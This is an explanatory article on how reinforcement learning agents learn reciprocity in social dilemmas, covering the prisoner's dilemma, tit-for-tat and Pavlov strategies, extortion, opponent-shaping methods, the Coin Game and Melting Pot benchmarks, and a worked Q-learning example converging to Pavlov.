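# Learned reciprocity and cooperation between reinforcement learning agents in partially competitive environments

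## The prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity and three kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward also depends on what the other agents, its co-players, do. In a partially competitive environment, the agents can all gain by working together, but each can also gain at the others' expense.

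Much of the research on partially competitive environments examines whether agents that pursue only their own reward can learn reciprocity, which means cooperating only as long as the co-player does. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that a co-player's reciprocity gives a self-interested learner a reason to cooperate, while unconditional cooperation does not.

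The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent.

### One round and many rounds

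Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs most common in the literature, they receive the following rewards, the row player's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever its co-player does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the co-player defects. But if both defect, each gets only 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma is an example of a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting, at least in the short run, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

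Three other games with two players and two moves recur in the experiments. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff and is an equilibrium, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst payoff, so cooperating requires trust. In Chicken, each player does best to drive straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives straight. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the players have no shared interest and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

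Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can now answer today's defection tomorrow. Three terms from reinforcement learning describe the repeated game. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next move, or the probability of each move, in every situation it can distinguish. The return is the total reward that the agent tries to maximise, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, is the weight that an agent gives to reward one step later:

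return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent that receives the same reward r in every round therefore has a return of r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, steady mutual cooperation gives each agent a return of 30, and steady mutual defection gives each a return of 10.

One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Either way, there must be no known last round. If there were one, both players would defect in it whatever had happened before, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before it. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

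### Four policies with a memory of one round

A memory-one policy depends only on what both players did in the previous round. There are four possible previous rounds, so a table of four responses and an opening move describes such a policy completely. Four of these policies come up again and again:

| Previous round (own move, co-player's move) | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
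|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (opening move) | D | C | C | C |
| C, C | D | C | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | C | D | D |
| D, D | D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last move. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. It needs only one round of memory, because its own defection in the previous round is enough to make it defect again. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move last round and defects otherwise.

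The three reciprocating policies behave the same way as long as nobody defects. They differ once one of two cooperating players defects by mistake. Two grim-trigger players get stuck in mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and if such mistakes keep happening, their average reward over a long game falls to 2.25, the same as for two players who toss coins. Two Pavlov players both defect once and then both return to cooperation. But against a co-player that always defects, Pavlov cooperates every other round and gets nothing for it.

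Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But in a close replication of Axelrod's set-up in the 2000s, it came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well against every mix of opponents. The best policy therefore depends on who the co-players are, and when the co-players are also learning, their policies keep changing.

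### When mutual cooperation withstands a defection

A player who defects gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3). Whether cooperation can last between two players with the same policy depends on how much the player then loses through the co-player's response, and how heavily it weighs that loss.

Take grim trigger first. After a defection the co-player defects for ever, so the best the defector can do is defect too, for 1 per round. Cooperation holds if

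3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which gives γ ≥ 1/2.

Against tit-for-tat, the defector has a cheaper way out. It can defect once, accept the 0 that comes from cooperating while the co-player retaliates, and be back at mutual cooperation from the third round. Only the first two rounds differ from steady cooperation, so the comparison is

3 + 3γ ≥ 5 + 0, which gives γ ≥ 2/3.

Alternating defection and cooperation forever leads to the same threshold. Defecting in every round is easier to deter, requiring a discount factor of only 1/2. Tit-for-tat therefore requires more patience from players than grim trigger does, because it forgives defection.

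Pavlov forgives on even better terms. After a lone defection the co-player defects once. If the defector does the same, the round ends in mutual defection, which Pavlov treats as a signal to cooperate again. The defector has collected 5 and 1 where it would have had 3 and 3:

3 + 3γ ≥ 5 + γ, which gives γ ≥ 1.

No discount factor below 1 meets this condition. With these payoffs, a player facing Pavlov does best by defecting in every round. This earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 with the larger rewards first.

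The result for Pavlov depends heavily on the payoffs. Let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. The thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) for grim trigger, (T − R)/(R − S) for tit-for-tat and (T − R)/(R − P) for Pavlov. Raising T and R by one point each, to 6 and 4, lowers Pavlov's threshold from 1 to 2/3. A difference of a point or two in reward may therefore determine whether agents in an experiment can learn Pavlov.

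These thresholds apply to players who have cooperated in every round so far. A learning agent usually has to choose the right response in other situations too. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) applied this stricter test to all sixteen deterministic memory-one policies, checking whether all four of a policy's responses are the best available against a co-player with the same policy. Only three policies pass for at least some range of discount factors: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov.

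After a lone defection, two tit-for-tat players alternate between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round. Either could restore 3 per round by letting one defection go unanswered. Retaliating is therefore a mistake at any discount factor high enough to sustain cooperation, so tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. It can still form a Nash equilibrium, since players who both cooperate from the start never have to retaliate.

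Always defect is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Against a co-player that defects regardless, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change the co-player's later moves. There are further equilibria when strategies can use longer memories and random moves. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any level of cooperation in equilibrium, from none to complete. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is therefore little guide to how agents will behave. Their behaviour depends on which equilibrium their learning process selects.

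### Extortion

Conditional play can be unfair. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can choose its four cooperation probabilities to force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average rewards, whatever the co-player does. In the extortionate version, the player's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always a chosen multiple of the co-player's surplus.

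For a multiple of 3, one such policy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the co-player alone defected, 7/26 after the extorter alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If the co-player always defects, both players get 1. If it always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 and the extorter gets about 3.73. Full cooperation is therefore the co-player's best response, even though the extorter gets three quarters of the surplus. With a multiple of 1, the surpluses are equal, and tit-for-tat is one of the policies that enforce this.

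An agent that only adjusts its play to increase its own reward is easy to extort. Press and Dyson simulated co-players that improved their own score in small steps against a fixed extorter with a multiple of 5. All of them ended up giving the extorter its maximum score, about 3.94, while scoring about 1.59 themselves. Press and Dyson had numerical evidence for this but no general proof. A co-player that expects the extorter to react can instead refuse to concede, which lowers both scores, in the hope of getting better terms.

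Extortion also does badly against itself. If each of two players insists on a larger surplus than the other, the only consistent outcome is that neither gets a surplus and both receive 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that extortion therefore does not last in an evolving population. Extortion can succeed against people, however. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the extortionate programs had a final average payoff above that of mutual cooperation. High cooperation by one agent is therefore poor evidence of reciprocity unless one also looks at how the rewards are divided.

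### What each kind of learner takes as fixed

Every learning agent holds something constant while it works out how to change its own policy. Three kinds of learner differ in what they hold constant.

An independent learner, or naive learner, treats the co-player's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment and does not model the co-player separately. It tries moves, observes the results, and shifts towards moves that have brought higher rewards. With θ₁ and θ₂ as the parameters of the two agents' policies and J₁(θ₁, θ₂) as the first agent's return, the independent learner changes θ₁ in the direction that would raise J₁ if θ₂ stayed fixed.

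An opponent-modelling learner predicts what the co-player will do and chooses a good reply. It treats the co-player's policy as fixed but unknown, so it does not predict how that policy will change. The classic example is fictitious play, in which a player counts how often its co-player has made each move and replies to those frequencies. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads to defection, because defection is the best reply to any frequency. A learner that models how the co-player responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round can do better, since it can detect tit-for-tat and learn that cooperating with it brings a higher return than defecting.

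An anticipatory learner takes into account how its behaviour changes what the co-player learns. What it holds fixed is the co-player's learning rule. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the best-known early method, the agent assumes that its co-player is an independent learner about to make one update, Δθ₂, and improves its return after that update. It raises

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁))

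instead of J₁(θ₁, θ₂). The update Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because the co-player's reward depends on how the first agent behaves. An agent that answers cooperation with cooperation makes its co-player's next update more cooperative, and the formula gives it credit for that. Researchers call this steering of a co-player's learning opponent shaping. The kinds can overlap: as Zhao and colleagues note, an agent that cannot read its co-player's θ₂ has to infer the policy from observed moves, so an anticipatory learner may contain an opponent model.

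The assumption of a fixed co-player fails when both agents learn at once. Suppose that at γ = 0.9 an agent has found that cooperating with its co-player is worth 30. If the co-player's own updates meanwhile turn it into an unconditional defector, cooperating for ever is worth 0 and the agent's estimate is out of date. When the agent adapts, it changes the co-player's environment, and the co-player adapts in turn. The usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that the environment does not change. Usui and Ueda avoided the problem by having the players take turns learning while the other's policy was held fixed, so their analysis identifies the resting points but leaves open where simultaneous learners end up.

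Two agents that learn simultaneously also tend to be pushed towards defection before either has given the other a reason to cooperate. If they start with random policies, each cooperates about half the time, whatever happened before. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's payoff by 1.5 on average in the current round and does not raise it in the next, because the co-player is not yet responding to it. To make cooperation worthwhile at γ = 0.9, even a co-player that always returns cooperation must answer at least 74 per cent of defections with a defection, since the agent gains 2 by defecting once and loses 0.9 × 3 in the next round only if the co-player retaliates.

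Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a simple independent learner playing against a copy of itself can switch from always defecting to the Pavlov strategy if its initial reward estimates are optimistic enough and the payoffs make Pavlov an equilibrium.

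## Test environments and how reciprocity is measured

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing the move labelled C. Most environments used to study learned reciprocity have no such label. Agents walk around a grid and pick things up, and cooperating or defecting takes a sequence of moves. Researchers therefore have to decide which sequences count as cooperation, and then test whether an agent cooperates only if its co-player does.

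### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced the Coin Game, the most widely used of these environments, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

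A coin raises the joint reward by 1 if its owner takes it and lowers it by 1 if the other player does, because the taker gains 1 and the owner loses 2. If both players take coins regardless of colour, about half the coins go to the wrong player, and the expected joint gain per coin is 0. If each player takes only coins of its own colour, the joint gain per coin is 1.

Now suppose that one coin of each colour appears, and that two players who want the same coin are equally likely to reach it first. The expected rewards are then as follows, the row player's first:

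| | Co-player takes only its own | Co-player takes any coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes only its own** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Takes any coin** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

This is a fairly mild prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a player who copied its co-player's behaviour from the previous pair of coins would deter defection as long as the co-player weighted the next pair at least a third as much as the current one. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the minimum weight is two thirds.

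Learning to respond at all is the harder part, because the grid shows where the coins are but not who took the last one. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent that sees only the current screen and has no memory cannot sustain cooperation, because it cannot respond to earlier behaviour.

Several versions of the game are in use, and their scores are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues use a 3×3 grid with a single coin that changes colour each time an agent collects it. The highest average reward is 1/3 per step. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a 3×3 grid that always holds one coin of each colour, so a cooperator always has a coin of its own to collect. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use a 5×5 grid where coins appear at random over 500 steps,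 and full cooperation yields a joint total of about 50. They decline to compare their numbers with Lerer and Peysakhovich's because they rebuilt the game themselves.

Small details of the code matter. An early implementation gave the red agent every coin that both players reached at once. Zhao and colleagues fixed this and other bugs. They warn that nobody can reproduce the original LOLA results on the corrected game.

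### Apples, prey, rivers and bargaining

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind introduced two environments, Gathering and Wolfpack, in 2017. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and an agent that takes two hits is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. This is much like Stag Hunt, since a wolf that waits for its partner does well only if the partner comes.

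Commons Harvest tests restraint. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that has lost its last apple never recovers. Each agent gains by eating the apple in front of it, but doing so slows regrowth for the whole group. In the open version, any agent can reach every patch. The closed version puts the apples in two rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can defend a room with a beam. In the partnership version, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents.

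Clean Up tests whether agents contribute to a shared resource. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Eccles and colleagues start each episode with slightly too much waste in the river for any apples to grow. Agents get no reward for cleaning, and while they are at the river they can't be in the orchard to collect apples as they appear.

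In negotiation games, agents bargain instead of moving around a grid. In Deal or No Deal, published by Mike Lewis and colleagues in 2017, two agents see the same small collection of books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the full set. The agents exchange messages, and then each states a division. If the divisions conflict, both score 0. Suppose one agent wants the hats and the other wants the balls, but both value the book. An agent that insists on the book gets a higher score if its co-player gives way, but both score 0 if it does not, which is the structure of Chicken. A reciprocal agent would concede more to a co-player that had conceded earlier.

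### Melting Pot and SocialJax

Agents that train together can learn behavior that works only with each other. DeepMind's Melting Pot suite (2021, enlarged in 2022) therefore tests agents with held-out partners. Researchers train a population in one of the suite's environments by any method. The test then mixes some of these agents with background agents that were not part of their training. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The score is the average reward of the trained agents alone, so a high score can come from cooperating well with unfamiliar agents or from exploiting those that cooperate.

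Melting Pot is slow to run. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a set of such environments to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of the Coin Game take under 3 hours in SocialJax and about 150 hours with a standard training library on Melting Pot. The suite has nine environments: the Coin Game, the three versions of Commons Harvest, Clean Up, and four others. In Coop Mining, agents can dig iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Mushrooms, some mushrooms feed only the agent that eats them and others feed the rest of the group. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens and then meet to play the matrix game with the tokens they hold.

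To check that each environment is a social dilemma, Guo and colleagues mixed cooperators and defectors in varying proportions and plotted the average reward of each type in a Schelling diagram. The cooperators came from groups trained on the total reward of all agents, and the defectors from groups in which each agent trained on its own reward. An agent can be tempted to defect by greed, when defecting earns more reward if most co-players cooperate, or by fear, when it earns more if most of them defect. Clean Up showed greed, because an agent can eat apples while others clean, although apples grow only if at least three agents clean. Commons Harvest and the Coin Game showed fear but no greed, since an agent among cooperators earned more by cooperating.

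For the Coin Game, this conflicts with the payoff table above, in which a player gains half a point per pair of coins by taking from a cooperator. The conflict probably arises because the diagram compares two particular trained policies. The defectors had learned among other defectors, and a policy trained to exploit cooperators might well have done better.

### Measures based on reward

The simplest measure is collective return, the sum of all agents' rewards. It shows whether a group avoided the worst outcome, but not who got the reward or why the agents cooperated.

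Equality, which Julien Pérolat and colleagues applied to a harvesting game in 2017, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns. With N agents and returns Rᵢ,

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

An equality of 1 means that all agents earned the same. The scale can mislead with only two players, because equality cannot fall below 0.5 even if one of them takes everything. An extorter that takes three quarters of the surplus from a full cooperator still produces an equality of 0.84. Two players who always defect have an equality of 1. In the Coin Game the measure can fail, because the formula divides by the players' total, and two greedy players have an expected total of 0.

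Sustainability, from the same 2017 work, is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 500 for a group that harvests steadily and about 50 for one that picks every apple in the first 100 steps. But a group that collects only one apple, at step 900, scores 900, so sustainability means little without the collective return.

### Measures based on behaviour

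The mutual cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. Two unconditional cooperators have a rate of 100 per cent. Two tit-for-tat players who take turns defecting after a mistake have a rate of 0, although both reciprocate perfectly.

Grid games have no moves labelled "cooperate" or "defect", so cooperation has to be measured indirectly. The usual measure in the Coin Game is the own-coin share, the proportion of collected coins that match the collector's colour. It is about 0.5 for greedy agents and 1 for full cooperators. Small rises above 0.5 are weak evidence of cooperation. Lee and colleagues tested whether an agent designed to reciprocate raised its co-player's share above 0.52, and found that one of two control pairs, made up entirely of independent learners, also exceeded 0.52.

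The number of own-colour coins collected is a worse measure than their share of all coins collected, because it leaves out the coins that agents take from each other. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, self-interested agents collected about 101 coins of their own colour, while agents trained on the total reward collected 164. The collective returns were much further apart, at 39 for the self-interested agents and 164 for the others. The difference between 101 and 39 implies that the self-interested agents also took about 62 coins from each other.

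In Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues measure cooperation by counting the apples left on the map, so harvesting too little can look like cooperation. In the open version, agents trained with a penalty for keeping reward that could have gone to others left about 38 apples, while agents trained on the total reward left about 24. The penalized agents were more altruistic but earned only about 255, compared with 420 for the other group, because the apples they left for others often went uneaten.

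The most direct evidence of reciprocity is the probability of cooperating after each joint outcome. Zhao and colleagues report these probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma for POLA, their modification of LOLA. With neural-network policies and a moderate reward for cooperating, POLA agents cooperated with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation and 0.45 after a round in which only the co-player had defected. Because these are averages over 20 runs, the 0.45 could mean that every agent forgives about half of all defections, or that about half the agents always forgive and the rest never do.

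The four probabilities also do not fully describe agents with longer memories, and the measure does not apply directly to grid games. A rough equivalent in the Coin Game is to record whether each player last picked up nothing, its own coin or the other player's coin. This gives nine combinations for the two players, which Lee and colleagues use as an input to their learning rule. One could measure cooperation separately in each.

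### Exploitability and the share of successful runs

Exploitability is how much a partner trained specifically against an agent can gain. To measure it, Lee and colleagues freeze the agent's learning rule, train a new exploiter against it, and subtract what a reference strategy earns against the same rule from what the exploiter earns. The reference is random play in Matching Pennies and tit-for-tat in the other matrix games.

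Under this definition, fixed policies that cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma are exploitable. An exploiter earns 5 per round against an unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat earns 3, so exploitability is 2. Exploitability is 0 for tit-for-tat. Over a long game, it is also 0 for an agent that always defects, because no opponent can earn more than 1 per round against it. Low exploitability therefore doesn't show that an agent cooperates. Measured values are also only lower bounds, because a better-trained exploiter might have earned more.

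Learning is partly random, so the same method can produce cooperation in one run and defection in the next. Many papers therefore report the share of runs that succeed, which requires a threshold for success. Zhao and colleagues count a run as having found tit-for-tat if the agents earn more than 80 per cent of the best joint reward and cooperate with probability below 0.65 after a co-player's defection. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary and also publish the underlying probabilities. Two grim-trigger players would meet both criteria, so a run counted as tit-for-tat may have found a different strategy.

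An average score can mislead when it is reported without the share of runs that succeeded. In one of Lee and colleagues' checks, three runs of a method scored 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4 in the Coin Game, against a pass mark of 15.4. The average, 15.2, is just below the pass mark, but two of the three runs failed. Three runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Two successes out of three, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 99 per cent.

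### Probes that separate reciprocity from other cooperation

In self-play without mistakes, two unconditional cooperators earn 3 each per round, and so do two tit-for-tat players, because no player ever defects. High joint reward in self-play therefore does not show that agents reciprocate.

Lerer and Peysakhovich list four properties that a reciprocating agent should share with tit-for-tat. It should resist defectors while benefiting from cooperators, cooperate with other conditional cooperators, return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and make cooperation its partner's best choice. Testing for these properties requires partners other than a copy of the agent. The table gives long-run average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma, with the tested agent's reward listed first. The learner is a co-player that finds its best reply to the tested agent and has a discount factor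 above 2/3.

| Policy tested | Copy of itself | Always-defector | Always-cooperator | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Testing an agent against an always-defector distinguishes tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation but not from unconditional defection, so the results have to be read together with self-play results. Zhao and colleagues run both tests in the Coin Game, using a scripted defector that takes the shortest path to any coin. POLA agents earned close to the maximum with each other and close to 0 against the defector, which is the best result available against it. An agent that kept taking only its own coins would have steadily lost points against the defector.

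Pairing an agent with a partner that always cooperates shows whether the agent takes advantage of generosity. The test may also need to make the agent defect once by mistake. Pavlov, for example, cooperates with such a partner indefinitely, but if it defects once by accident and the partner doesn't retaliate, it keeps defecting from then on.

Testing an agent against a co-player that learns shows whether the agent's behaviour gives the co-player reason to cooperate, but both players' moves have to be examined. Lee and colleagues found that an independent learner cooperated with their agent in 92.9 per cent of rounds, while the agent itself cooperated in only 16.4 per cent. The agent had successfully steered the learner towards cooperation and exploited it. They then repeated the games with the agent's policy frozen as it stood at the end of the first series. The learner cooperated in only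 14.1 per cent of these rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on the agent changing its policy as the learner changed.

One can also run this test in reverse by removing the reciprocating partners. Eccles and colleagues trained self-interested agents alongside agents built to match their co-players' level of cooperation. When training continued without the reciprocating agents, the self-interested ones went back to free-riding. This is good evidence that their partners' responses had sustained their cooperation.

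The remaining test pairs an agent with a stranger, meaning an agent from a separate training run or a different method. Pairing agents from separate runs of the same method is the easier version of this test, and Lee and colleagues found that their agents cooperated about as well across runs as with exact copies. When the strangers come from other methods, the result depends heavily on which agents take part. Adding one entrant to Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament moved their method from first place to third.

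## Independent Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma and in price setting

Q-learning is one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The agent keeps a table of estimates written Q(s, a), each standing for the return that it expects if it makes move a in situation s and plays as well as it can from then on. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who remembers one round can face four situations and has two moves in each, so its table has eight entries. After every round the agent corrects one of them:

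Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation the move led to, and max Q(s′, ·) is the highest estimate in that situation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry shifts towards the new evidence.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and that after mutual cooperation the agent values cooperating again at 20 and defecting at less than 20. Both players cooperate and each earn 3. The new evidence is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the entry for cooperating rises from 20 to 20.1. If both players keep cooperating, the entry climbs towards 30, the discounted return from mutual cooperation forever.

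The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by making a different one. If the co-player's policy is fixed and the agent keeps trying every move in every situation, its estimates converge to the correct values. Exploration can fail even against a fixed co-player, as Usui and Ueda found when they trained a Q-learner against grim trigger. With their payoffs (6, 4, 1 and 0) and a discount factor of 0.2, defecting for ever is worth 6.25 and cooperating for ever only 5, yet the learner learned to keep cooperating. Grim trigger defects for ever after a single defection, so the learner could test a defection from mutual cooperation only once, and one update from a starting estimate of 0 left its estimate for that move far too low. When Usui and Ueda made the grim-trigger player err in 1 per cent of its moves, mutual cooperation occasionally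 returned, so the learner could try defecting again and learned to defect.

### Early experiments with two learners

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against other Q-learners. They varied how many past rounds a learner saw and how its exploration changed over time. They also compared lookup tables with recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

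Every learner found the best reply to tit-for-tat, which depends on the learner's discount factor γ. For the standard payoffs, Usui and Ueda's formulas imply that the best reply is to defect in every round if γ is below 1/4, to alternate between defection and cooperation if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to cooperate in every round if γ is higher. Training against tit-for-tat therefore rewards a patient learner for cooperating unconditionally, and a defector could easily exploit an agent that learned this policy perfectly.

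Learning against another learner was harder. Sandholm and Crites say this is because the co-player kept adapting and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. The agents that did best had longer histories, used lookup tables and explored for longer.

Longer histories do not remove the uncooperative equilibrium, however. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that policies that form an equilibrium between learners with short memories still form one when both learners can remember more. Always defect therefore remains an equilibrium at any memory length, as do grim trigger and Pavlov when the discount factor allows them. Extending the memory from one round to two does increase the number of deterministic policies from 16 to 65,536, and Ueda found three memory-two policies that form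 equilibria.

### From always defect to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues asked which equilibrium Q-learning selects. They studied a strict form of self-play in which both players read their moves from the same Q-table, and the algorithm updates that table from the first player's experience.

This process can settle on a policy only if that policy is optimal according to the value estimates it produces. With one round of memory, the policies that meet this condition are the three that Usui and Ueda had found: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat does not meet it.

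The experiments use payoffs controlled by a number g between 1 and 2, which sets the incentive to cooperate. At g = 1.8 they are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Defect** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Pavlov is a resting point if exploration is rare and the discount factor γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). Here the threshold is (3.8 − 3.6)/(3.6 − 2) = 0.125, well below the 0.6 used in the experiments. Bertrand and colleagues later restate the condition with T − P in the numerator, which would require an impossible discount factor above 1.125. This appears to be a misprint, since their appendix derives the original form.

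Learners reach Pavlov by first learning a policy called lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects in every other situation. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This gives both players experience of cooperating at the same time, although they do not settle on lose-shift.

For the example payoffs, the theorem requires the following starting values:

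- The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection lies between 5 and 6.5. Permanent mutual defection is worth 5.
- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation lies between 6.5 and 9. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9.
- The estimate for defecting after mutual defection is lower than the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

The players also start out preferring to defect in every situation. One starting table that fits gives cooperation and defection values of 6 and 7 after mutual defection, and 8 and 8.5 after mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the update rule then produces this sequence:

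| Rounds | Both players | Estimate that changes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–17** | Defect | Defecting after mutual defection | 7 to just under 6 |
| **18, 20, 22** | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual defection | 6 to 6.69 |
| **19, 21** | Defect | Defecting after mutual cooperation | 8.5 to 7.99 |
| **23 onwards** | Cooperate | Cooperating after mutual cooperation | 8 towards 9 |

In the first 17 rounds, both players defect, and the estimate for defecting falls because defection is worth less than the table predicted. The estimate for cooperating stays at 6 because neither player tries it, and in round 18 it becomes the higher of the two. Both players then cooperate and earn 3.6. By round 21, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation has fallen below 8 for the same reason. Both players are now using the Pavlov strategy, and they keep using it.

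The outcome depends largely on the starting values. The estimate of 6 for cooperating is optimistic, since cooperating once against a permanent defector is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8. If it had started at 4, defection would never have looked worse than cooperation, and the players would have defected forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 6 instead of 8, the players would have stayed in lose-shift, cooperating every other round.

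The shared table matters just as much because it makes both players switch in the same round, so the first time one cooperates, the other does too, and each earns 3.6. A learner with its own table might switch before its co-player, earn 1.8, and learn not to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, since the proofs depend on it. They point to simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn (2023) in which learners without a common table moved between several policies but played Pavlov most of the time. This suggests that cooperation can survive without a shared table, though less stably.

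A second theorem covers learners that explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the learners move with high probability from the always-defect policy to what Bertrand and colleagues call a cooperative policy. In the formal statement, this policy can be either lose-shift or Pavlov, so the theorem does not guarantee lasting mutual cooperation. In simulations, too, the learners cooperated only when exploration was rare, and they did not cooperate at all when the exploration rate ε was 0.2.

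### The deep Q-learning experiment

Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the table with a small neural network, a method called deep Q-learning. Nobody can set a network's starting estimates entry by entry, so they first trained it against a player that moved at random. The best reply to a random player is to defect in every round, so the network began self-play as a defector.

This pre-training also makes the initial Q-values optimistic, because a random player cooperates half the time. At g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, defecting against such a player is worth 7.25 and cooperating once is worth 7.05, more than the 5 that two permanent defectors can expect. The value of 7.05 exceeds the theorem's limit of 6.5 for cooperating after mutual defection, but a Q-table that starts from these values still reaches Pavlov within ten rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient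 but not necessary.

The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 of 10,000 iterations, but through a different sequence of changes from the tabular agent. It first learned to cooperate after rounds in which only it had cooperated, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Finally, it learned to defect after rounds in which only it had cooperated, which is the response that makes Pavlov hard to exploit.

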